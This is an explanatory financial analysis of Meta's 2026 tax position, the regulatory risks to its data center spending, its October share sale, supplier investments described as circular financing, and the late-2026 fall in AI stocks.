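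On 18 February 2026 the US Treasury eased the minimum tax for companies that had not yet deducted research costs from earlier years. Meta then recorded the $8.03 billion benefit that headlines called a "break". It reversed about half of the earlier charge.

Meta's tax rate for the third quarter was high, at 24%, because a one-off charge of $9.89 billion reduced its profit but did little to reduce its tax. Without the charge, the rate would have been 17%, which implies that the charge saved Meta only about $750 million in tax. A fully deductible expense of that size would have saved about $2.1 billion.

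| Period | Reported tax rate | Rate without the one-off item | One-off item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 87% | about 14% | $15.93 billion tax charge |
| First quarter of 2026 | −23% | about 14% | $8.03 billion tax benefit |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 24% | 17% | $9.89 billion legal charge |
| January to September 2026 | 2% | about 17% | $8.03 billion tax benefit |

The 2026 figures, except the 24%, come from Gioino. The first 14% comes from removing the $15.93 billion charge from Meta's 2025 accounts. Meta expected a tax rate of 15% to 17% for the fourth quarter. Together, these figures put its underlying rate at around 14% to 17%, a few points below the 21% federal rate.

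That gap shows better than the 2% figure how much Meta could lose if Congress or the IRS took away its tax breaks. At the pace of the first nine months, Meta earns about $71 billion a year before tax, so a rate of 21% instead of 17% would cost it about $2.9 billion a year. The $3.9 billion research credit equals more than 5% of that profit, enough on its own to account for the gap, although other deductions and credits also affect the rate.

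### How a new rule would reach Meta's accounts

#### Taxes on equipment

Many American states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Louisiana, where Meta is building Hyperion, passed such an exemption in 2024. If a state ended its exemption, Meta's capex there would rise, because accountants include sales tax in the cost of the equipment. Its profit would fall gradually, as the servers depreciated.

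In February 2026 Illinois governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new tax incentives for data centers. Such a pause affects future projects more than existing ones, because states often promise these incentives for decades in return for a minimum investment.

EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026) reports that Meta repeated its 2026 capex forecast when it launched the share sale. A hypothetical 5% levy on $140 billion, the midpoint of that forecast, would cost $7 billion. The rate is realistic, since state sales taxes are commonly between 4% and 7%, but no single state could tax everything Meta builds, and sales taxes generally don't apply to land or construction workers' pay. Reaching $7 billion would require a national levy on all data center spending. If servers last five years, such a levy would reduce free cash flow by $7 billion in the year of purchase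 and profit by $1.4 billion in each of the next five years.

Congress could also make companies wait longer to deduct the cost of equipment. For $10 billion of servers, an immediate deduction at a 21% tax rate saves $2.1 billion in the first year, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves $420 million a year. The total saving is the same, but the company has $1.68 billion less cash in the first year, when it is also paying for the servers. That delay would matter to a company with falling free cash flow.

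#### Electricity and AI use

A tax on electricity is an operating expense. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost about $88 million a year. Meta was building four superclusters of one gigawatt each, and the same tax on all four would cost about $350 million a year.

Regulators can have a similar effect by changing who pays for the grid. In March 2026 Meta and other technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. The cost is an operating expense if Meta pays through its electricity rates, and capex if it builds and owns a power plant. A law requiring the same thing would add less of a burden now that Meta has already agreed to pay, but it would be harder to abandon than the pledge if Meta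 were short of money.

Governments could also tax the use of AI, for example by charging for each token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. The AI developer Anthropic included this idea in a list of possible policies in October 2025. A token tax would be an operating expense. The cost to Meta would depend heavily on how the tax defined AI use, because Meta uses much of its computing power to choose advertisements and posts rather than to sell chatbot text. A tax on computing would cover that activity, but a tax on AI services sold to customers might exclude most of it.

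#### Limits on building

In February 2026, two New York legislators proposed pausing permits for new data centers for at least three years. A limit like this would first reduce capital spending, which would raise free cash flow for a while, but it could do more harm than a tax.

Meta owes $121.4 billion on its contracts in 2027, and chip suppliers have no obligation to wait for a permit. If $10 billion of servers with a five-year useful life sat in a warehouse for six months, they would lose about $1 billion of their value. This loss might not appear in operating expense at first, because depreciation usually begins when equipment is ready for use. Meta would also lose whatever the servers could have earned, or would have to rent computing power elsewhere, which is an operating expense.

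Limits on grid connection have much the same effect, except that the company may already have paid for the building. Texas passed a law in 2025 that sets conditions for large new electricity users and lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. Meta can reduce this risk by installing its own generators or batteries, but that would increase its capex.

#### Testing, audits and reports

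New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California has had a similar law in force since January 2026. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Meta's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg calls Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", so Meta would have difficulty arguing that such laws don't apply to it.

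People do most of the work these laws require, and their pay is an operating expense. If Meta hired 500 more specialists at a total cost of $500,000 each per year, it would spend an extra $250 million a year, about 0.3% of its research and development costs at the third-quarter rate. The additional cost may be lower because Meta already tests its models and one safety framework could meet the requirements of several states.

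The fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is at most $1 million, about two minutes of Meta's revenue. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the maximum would be roughly $6 billion. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, saying that it created legal uncertainty, but the company must still follow the law behind the code.

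### Which rules could affect the share sale?

The estimates above differ by a factor of thousands:

| Rule or event | Where the cost appears | Illustrative cost to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 5% levy on $140 billion of capex | Capex, then depreciation | $7 billion a year |
| Largest EU fine on a general-purpose AI provider | Operating expense | about $6 billion, once |
| Loss of the research credit | Income tax | about $3.9 billion a year, at the 2025 level |
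| Six-month delay to $10 billion of servers | Lost useful life and income | at least $1 billion, once |
| One cent per kilowatt-hour on four gigawatts | Operating expense | $350 million a year |
| 500 more people for testing and audits | Operating expense | $250 million a year |
| Largest fine for a first RAISE Act violation | Operating expense | $1 million, once |

The rules most likely to change how much Meta has to raise are therefore taxes on construction, the loss of tax breaks and limits on building. The $7 billion levy would be more than three times the third-quarter cash shortfall. Meta would have to issue 11.2 million shares at $625 each to cover one year of the levy, diluting existing holders by a little over 0.4%. Meta could manage that once, but the levy would recur every year and grow with capex.

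Current state safety laws cost Meta too little to affect the financing. They would matter more if a government could stop Meta from releasing a model. A delay would reduce what Meta earns from its expensive computers, although it could still use many of them for advertising and existing products. A rule restricting advertising could be worse, since losing 1% of its ad sales would cost Meta about $2.5 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. An investor worried about AI regulation should therefore watch privacy rules on the data Meta's ad systems use, even if those rules don't mention frontier models.

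Proposition 40 belongs in none of these categories, because Zuckerberg would have paid it and Meta would not.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of taxes on data centers argue that other people bear some of the centers' costs. Utilities build power plants and transmission lines for new data centers and may charge households for part of the expense. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditor estimated in 2024 that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation. Supporters also object to giving tax breaks to companies that would probably build anyway. Data centers employ many construction workers but relatively few people once they open, so an exemption can be an expensive way to create permanent jobs.

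The industry replies that data centers pay large property taxes without adding many children to local schools or cars to local roads. Loudoun County in Virginia gets a large part of its tax revenue from them. Companies can also move a project to a state with lower taxes, so a state that taxes servers heavily may collect little. The possibility of moving is a strong argument against a tax in one state but a much weaker one against a national tax, because land and power are also limited in other countries. Opponents of a national tax warn that it would help China, whose companies would not pay it.

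The same Virginia study found that existing electricity rates had so far charged data centers appropriately for the costs they caused, as the industry argues, but the forecast for 2040 supports the industry's critics. Charging data centers for the grid capacity they use would address the problem more directly than a tax on chips, which would be the same whether a region had plenty of power or a shortage.

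Supporters of safety laws say that a developer keeps the profit from releasing a model quickly, while the public would suffer much of the harm if someone used it to attack computer systems or make a weapon. Testing and reporting give governments a chance to notice problems that a company has reason to overlook. Opponents say that states are writing overlapping rules for the same models and that lawmakers can't predict which tests will be useful. They also fear that audits will favor companies large enough to pay for them. Meta can't easily make this last objection for itself, because a company that can spend $34.91 billion on capital expenditures in a quarter can afford an auditor, and costly rules might even protect it from smaller rivals.

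Meta has spent money opposing state AI regulation. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a political committee that supports state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Current state laws cost Meta little, which suggests it was more concerned about what states might pass next, or about having to follow many different rules, than about existing fines.

### After the midterms

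Eight days after Meta priced its October offerings, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and they take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The article also reported that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly.

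President Donald Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. He signed the 2025 law that gave companies larger deductions, so he would probably veto a Democratic bill to remove them. A new federal tax on data centers in 2027 also looks unlikely. A safety law has a better chance, because some Republicans support one and the industry wants a single national standard. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If a national standard replaced those laws, Meta's compliance costs could fall even if some of its duties became stricter.

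Congress can investigate Meta without the president's agreement. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax legislation, and is in line to become its chair. In October he could only ask Meta about its research credit, but as chair he could hold hearings and, with the committee's support, issue subpoenas. An investigation could reveal how Meta decided which chips were experimental, and the IRS could use the findings, though the investigation would not by itself change the tax rules.

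State and local governments may act sooner than Congress. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January or February, and a county can refuse a building permit without waiting for a national AI policy. Meta can respond to these decisions more easily than to federal law by choosing other sites, except where it has already signed leases or begun construction.

Investors who bought Class A or preferred shares in October decided before the election, with less information than buyers of Class C shares will have. When Meta's lawyers write the prospectus supplement for the Class C sales, they will have to consider whether a general reference to "legislative, and regulatory concerns" is still enough.

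## Buyers, critics and the market, October to December 2026

Investors who bought Meta's Class A shares at $625 on 26 October paid about 12% less than the market price of a week earlier. On 19 October, two days before the third-quarter results, chief operating officer Javier Olivan sold 946 shares at an average of $707.20, according to Jones (2026), in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) COO Sells $669,011.20 in Stock*. By 30 November the price was back near the offer price. InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026) gives an average of $630.99 for a sale he planned that day. The price moved a lot in between:

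| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | $707.20 | Two days before the results |
| 22 October | about $648 | First trading day after the results |
| 23 October | about $642 | Last close before the share sale |
| 26 October | $630.56 | Meta launches the sale |
| 27 October | $620 | First trading day after pricing |
| 5 November | $605.08, after a low of $583.80 | AI shares slump |
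| 9 November | $641.37 | Partial recovery |
| Around 25 November | about $563 | After further falls |
| 30 November | $630.99 | Second recovery |

The first and last prices are the averages for Olivan's sales, and the 5 November price is from early afternoon. Prices marked "about" were calculated from reported percentages and market values.

### Bad news about Meta, then bad news about AI

Meta lost more than $124 billion of market value, or 7%, on 22 October (Ingham 2026, *Meta loses $124bn in value*). That is about $49 for each of its 2.54 billion shares. The Nasdaq index fell 2.6% the same day. If Meta had fallen by only that much, it would have lost about $46 billion, so roughly $78 billion of the loss came from news about Meta itself.

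Even that estimate is probably too low, because Meta helped cause the wider fall. *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, linked the sell-off to Meta's and Tesla's results, which made investors question the huge spending on AI. Nvidia's shares dropped 4.4% even though Meta, a big buyer of its chips, had just disclosed larger commitments. Investors apparently doubted that chip buyers could keep paying.

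Meta had other bad news besides its AI spending. A judge had ordered it to pay $25 billion in the New Mexico privacy case, equal to a fifth of the lost market value, and investors had just learned of the non-voting shares. Meta had also told them it would need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the coming years, perhaps starting that autumn, so they had several days to prepare for a share sale.

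This may be why the sale itself moved the price less. Meta fell 1.9% on 26 October. *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Down 1.6%* (Wilder, 2026) gives that day's close as $630.56. The shares closed at $620 on 27 October, already below the offer price. The two-day fall of about 3.4% cost shareholders some $57 billion, far more than the $700 million discount on the new shares. Shares in American companies have typically fallen by 2% to 3% when the company announces a share sale.

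AI stocks fell across the industry on 5 November, and the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the effect of the midterms on data center construction. Meta was down 4% in early afternoon trading. The slump in AI shares explains this much better than sales by Meta's executives, which Ryder (2026) blamed in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Down 4% on Insider Selling*.

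Meta's shares recovered to $641.37 on 9 November, up 5.1% in one day, according to Lincoln (2026) in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%*. A day later they traded at about $650, roughly 20% below their recent high, according to Prior (2026) in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Has Shed 20% From Its Peak*. That implies a high of about $810, so the shares had probably fallen about $100 before the October results.

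The recovery did not last, and *Meta Platforms Aktie* (2026) reports a new low for the month on 20 November. Five days later, CFi.CN's *Meta推300美元AI Charm设备 分析师预测股价涨52%* (2026) put analysts' average price target at $856, 52% above the market price, which implies a share price of about $563. By then the buyers of the 40 million Class A shares had lost about 10% of their money, or $2.5 billion, but the forward sale protected Meta from the fall in price.

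By 30 November those buyers were ahead by about 1%. Meta had fallen 11% since 19 October, close to the fall in the Nasdaq, which finished 4 December about 12% below its October record. Meta fell first, for reasons specific to the company, and other AI shares followed in November.

### Who bought the new shares

Investors ordered about five times as many Class A shares as Meta was offering. More than half of the shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders, and the 15 largest buyers received about 70%. News sites in several languages carried these figures, which all appear to come from one Bloomberg report of 27 October. Perfil's *Venta de acciones de Meta atrae demanda cinco veces mayor* (2026) is a Spanish version of it. Yicai's *Meta 250亿美元股票发行认购需求约为发行规模五倍* (2026) repeats the details in Chinese, and 杨, in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东*, credits Bloomberg.

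Bloomberg attributed the figures to people familiar with the deal, who asked for anonymity because the information was private. A Meta spokesman did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The people who see the orders for a share sale usually work for the company or its banks, which benefit if the sale looks popular. Nobody outside the deal can check the figures, though they may well be accurate.

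Orders for five times the shares on offer would total about $125 billion, but investors may not have wanted to spend that much. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a fifth of its order has a reason to ask for $500 million. If every fund did the same, orders would be five times the supply even though real demand only matched it.

The orders show only that there was enough demand to sell 40 million shares at a 2.7% discount. 杨 took them as a sign of great confidence in Meta's AI strategy, but the share price supports the more modest reading. Funds that had missed out on $100 billion of stock at $625 could have bought it on the exchange the next day for less, and if they had wanted anything like that amount, the price would have risen.

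The 15 largest buyers received about $17.5 billion of stock, an average of almost $1.2 billion each. Few investors can commit that much overnight, so some concentration was inevitable. Existing shareholders had an extra reason to buy, because buying let them avoid dilution. An investor with 1% of Meta could keep that percentage by buying 400,000 of the new Class A shares for $250 million.

Yicai calls the "long-term investors" "long-only", meaning funds that buy shares but do not bet against them. Such funds often hold for years but can sell after a week, so "long-term" is a loose description. The preferred stock also attracted orders for several times the amount available, according to Perfil.

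### Why chip makers bought shares in their customer

Before the sale, three of Meta's suppliers, Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom, told the company they might buy up to $5 billion of stock between them. EconoTimes noted that this interest was not binding and that Meta's filing did not list individual amounts. On 27 October, Meta announced that Nvidia planned to buy $3 billion of stock and AMD $1 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*).

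Meta did not say how much Broadcom was investing. Deutscher subtracted $4 billion from $5 billion and suggested that Broadcom would buy the remaining $1 billion, but the $5 billion was a maximum, so Broadcom could have bought less or nothing.

Nvidia and AMD announced wider business deals with Meta alongside their investments. Meta will use more of Nvidia's Rubin graphics processors, Vera central processors and networking equipment, and Nvidia will help Meta run its Muse models more cheaply. AMD said Meta had adopted Helios, its design for a rack of 72 graphics processors.

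At $625 a share, the suppliers' $5 billion would buy 8 million shares, only about 0.3% of Meta. But if all three companies spent the full amount and bought only Class A shares, they took a fifth of the $25 billion offering, and Nvidia was almost certainly among the 15 largest buyers.

Jadeja (2026), in *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer*, asked whether the purchases signaled confidence in Meta or "something far more calculated". Two market specialists in MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) leaned toward the second explanation. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion said chip makers need companies like Meta to keep spending. Bob Lang, who runs an options-trading service, said they had "a vested interest" in their biggest customers' ability to raise money.

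A supplier can profit from such an investment even if the shares do badly. If Nvidia's $3 billion helped it win $6 billion of extra orders, and it kept 75 cents of each dollar after the cost of making the chips, it would earn $4.5 billion before other expenses. It could then lose the whole investment and still be $1.5 billion ahead. Its purchase is therefore weak evidence that Meta's shares were worth $625.

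#### One dollar round the circle

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing, because the seller gives the customer money to buy its products. With one dollar, it works like this:

1. Nvidia pays Meta $1 for new stock.
2. Meta spends the $1 on Nvidia's chips.
3. Nvidia records $1 of revenue. If the chips cost 25 cents to make, it also records 75 cents of gross profit.

Nvidia has its dollar back, has spent 25 cents making the chips, and owns $1 of Meta stock. In effect it has swapped chips for shares, but its accounts show an ordinary sale. No one else has paid for anything. If Meta's shares later halve, Nvidia loses 50 cents on its investment, but the revenue it recorded stays the same.

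The money may take more than a year to circulate, because payment for the Class A shares stays with the banks until Meta delivers new stock. The problem remains despite this delay. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, told MarketWatch that investors need to know how much revenue comes from independent customers and how much from spending that companies in the same group support with their own investments.

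The suppliers' $5 billion would fund only a small part of Meta's purchases. At its third-quarter rate of capital expenditure, Meta spends that much in about 13 days. Chips are only part of that spending. If half of the roughly $140 billion Meta expects to spend in 2026 went on chips and servers, the suppliers' money would pay for about 7% of that year's chip and server purchases.

Meta also takes in $5 billion from advertising in about a week, so advertisers pay for far more of its chips than Nvidia does. The objection is stronger against suppliers' investments in young AI companies. When Nvidia announced in 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, OpenAI's revenue was far too small to pay for the computing power it planned to use.

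The purchases still increase the suppliers' risk. If Meta cut its spending because AI had disappointed, Nvidia would lose orders, and its Meta shares would probably fall too.

### The case for the spending

Shareholders who support the plan point first to advertising, where AI is already making money. Meta uses AI to predict which posts will keep people on its apps and which ads they will respond to. Better predictions let it show more ads and charge more for each one. When it launched the sale, Meta said its AI investments "are already generating tangible returns" in this way.

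Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, and CFi.CN reports double-digit growth in both the number of ads shown and the average price. A company that shows more ads often has to accept a lower price for each, so growth in both suggests advertisers found the ads more valuable. Excluding a legal charge, operating profit rose from about $20.5 billion to $22.9 billion.

The newest data centers' contribution to this growth is harder to measure. Meta does not publish results that exclude their effect, and some of the growth would have happened without them. Advertisers may also pay more because their own customers are spending more.

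Supporters also hope for new businesses, above all the Muse agent, an AI assistant that does tasks such as shopping and planning trips. In September Muse became the most downloaded app on iOS, and Meta's shares rose 11% in a day (Dina, 2026, *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*). That rise probably added more than $150 billion to Meta's value, which is more than the company lost on 22 October. Investors were willing to pay for AI when they could see a popular product.

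In late November Meta was preparing to sell Muse Charm, a $300 pocket device that lets people use the agent without a phone. CFi.CN argues that the device matters less for its sales than for building a daily habit, which would make Meta less dependent on Apple's and Google's phones.

Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, wrote that the plan reflected "the substantial capital needed to succeed in the AI race". He expects Meta to build a profitable AI business eventually, "although the path may not be linear". Brad Erickson of RBC Capital Markets told Ingham that investors who had held Meta shares over almost any period had made a lot of money, and that many of them credited Zuckerberg.

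CFi.CN counted 55 institutions whose overall rating was strong buy. Their average target of $856 is 37% above the October offer price. This target is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts usually set targets above the market price and many work for banks that want to sell the next offering.

### The case against it

Even without the legal charge, Meta's costs rose 36% in the third quarter, from about $30.7 billion to $41.7 billion, while its revenue rose 26%. Meta has yet to record most of the depreciation on the equipment it bought in 2026.

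Muse could add to the problem. Morgan Stanley estimated that it costs Meta up to $130 a month per user, according to a 12 October report on the website that published 杨's article. If 10 million people used Muse at that cost, Meta would spend $15.6 billion a year. By comparison, Meta's advertising brings in less than $6 a month for each person who uses its apps daily.

The same website reported that Meta expected to become ten times more cost-efficient in 2027, which would cut the $130 to $13. That is still more than twice the advertising income from an average user, so Muse would need subscriptions, commissions on purchases or much more valuable ads to make money. Commissions depend partly on other companies, and Dina reports that Amazon blocked the agent within a day of Meta's 11% jump in September.

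Meta is also behind the leading developers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, and Anthropic's model at 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The gap matters most if Meta wants to sell AI to programmers and businesses, who can easily switch to a better model. It matters less in advertising, which the index does not measure. Meta may also do well with cheap models, since it has billions of users to serve. Its Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

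Even on Meta's own timetable, the new businesses will not begin adding revenue until 2027, so advertising has to carry the spending until then.

Further share sales are perhaps the most immediate concern for someone who bought in October. Schackart is optimistic but expects investors to remain wary of further sales. If Meta raised $300 billion of the "hundreds of billions" by selling shares at $625, it would issue 480 million shares and increase the share count by about 19%, compared with 6% under the current plan. Meta would probably borrow much of the money instead, but shareholders do not know how much.

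### How much profit would justify $97.5 billion?

Investors usually want a higher return from shares than from government bonds, because shares are riskier. If they want 10% a year, $97.5 billion has to earn $9.75 billion a year after tax.

That is almost as much as Meta's net profit for the third quarter, which the legal charge had reduced. Meta earned about $52.5 billion after tax in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of $70 billion a year, so its annual profit would have to rise by about 14%.

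The 10% target is much harder to meet than the 6.1% rise in profit needed to keep the new shares from lowering profit per share. A 6.1% rise is about $4.3 billion a year, a return of 4.4% on the new money. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% in early December, so Meta could report higher profit per share and still have earned less on the money than its shareholders could have earned from those bonds.

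Meta must also earn enough from the new equipment to replace it as it wears out. The table's figures are based on the assumption that Meta spends the full $97.5 billion on long-lived assets and pays tax at 17%.

| $ billion a year | Assets last five years | Assets last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after tax | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Profit before tax | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Depreciation | 19.5 | 9.8 |
| Income needed after running costs | 31.2 | 21.5 |
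| As a percentage of current advertising revenue | 12.4% | 8.5% |

Servers may last about five years and buildings for decades, so the figure for a mix would fall between the two columns, or below both if Meta spent heavily on buildings. The income could come from extra revenue or lower costs elsewhere.

Meta's recent growth makes the target look achievable. Its third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $54 billion at an annual rate. But the added revenue also has to cover higher salaries, electricity and a return on the money Meta had already spent. Its capex for 2025 and 2026 will total about $212 billion. A 10% return on that would be $21 billion a year after tax, or 30% of current profit.

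This larger sum is the fairer test because the share sale will not fund separate data centers whose profits anyone could measure. Meta may pass that test if AI keeps improving its advertising, but would find it much harder if growth slowed to 10% while costs kept rising at the current rate.

### A harder market for the next sale

The number of Class C shares Meta would have to sell to raise the proposed $60 billion was changing with the share price even before sales could start. At $563 for an old share, a Class C share would be worth about $281.50, and Meta would have to sell 213 million. At the 30 November price, it would have to sell about 190 million.

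AI shares fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq lost 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and was almost 20% below its internal target. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described a deeper doubt about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify spending on chips and data centers.

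In Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, the technology analyst Luke Lango said OpenAI's trouble was more likely a shift in demand for AI than a fall in it, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day. Meta depends less than OpenAI on selling AI directly, but it has to raise money from many of the same investors, who may not distinguish carefully between the two companies in a sell-off.

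Meta also has more competition for that money. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, the day Meta launched its offering, and was trading by early December. OpenAI had cut its valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion after investors objected, according to Business Matters, the magazine that published Ingham's article. Lee told MarketWatch that few investors can provide as much money as AI companies now need, so Meta has to compete for funding as well as for chips.

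Borrowing instead would probably cost Meta more than it did earlier in 2026, when the company paid 5.25% on ten-year bonds. The government was paying only slightly less, 5.02%, on 4 December, and lenders want extra interest from a company. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

Share prices fell especially sharply at companies that depend on debt or on OpenAI. Oracle, which has a weak credit rating and a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5% on 4 December to its lowest price in more than three years. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, fell about 12%. These declines strengthen the argument for raising money from shareholders before the need becomes urgent.
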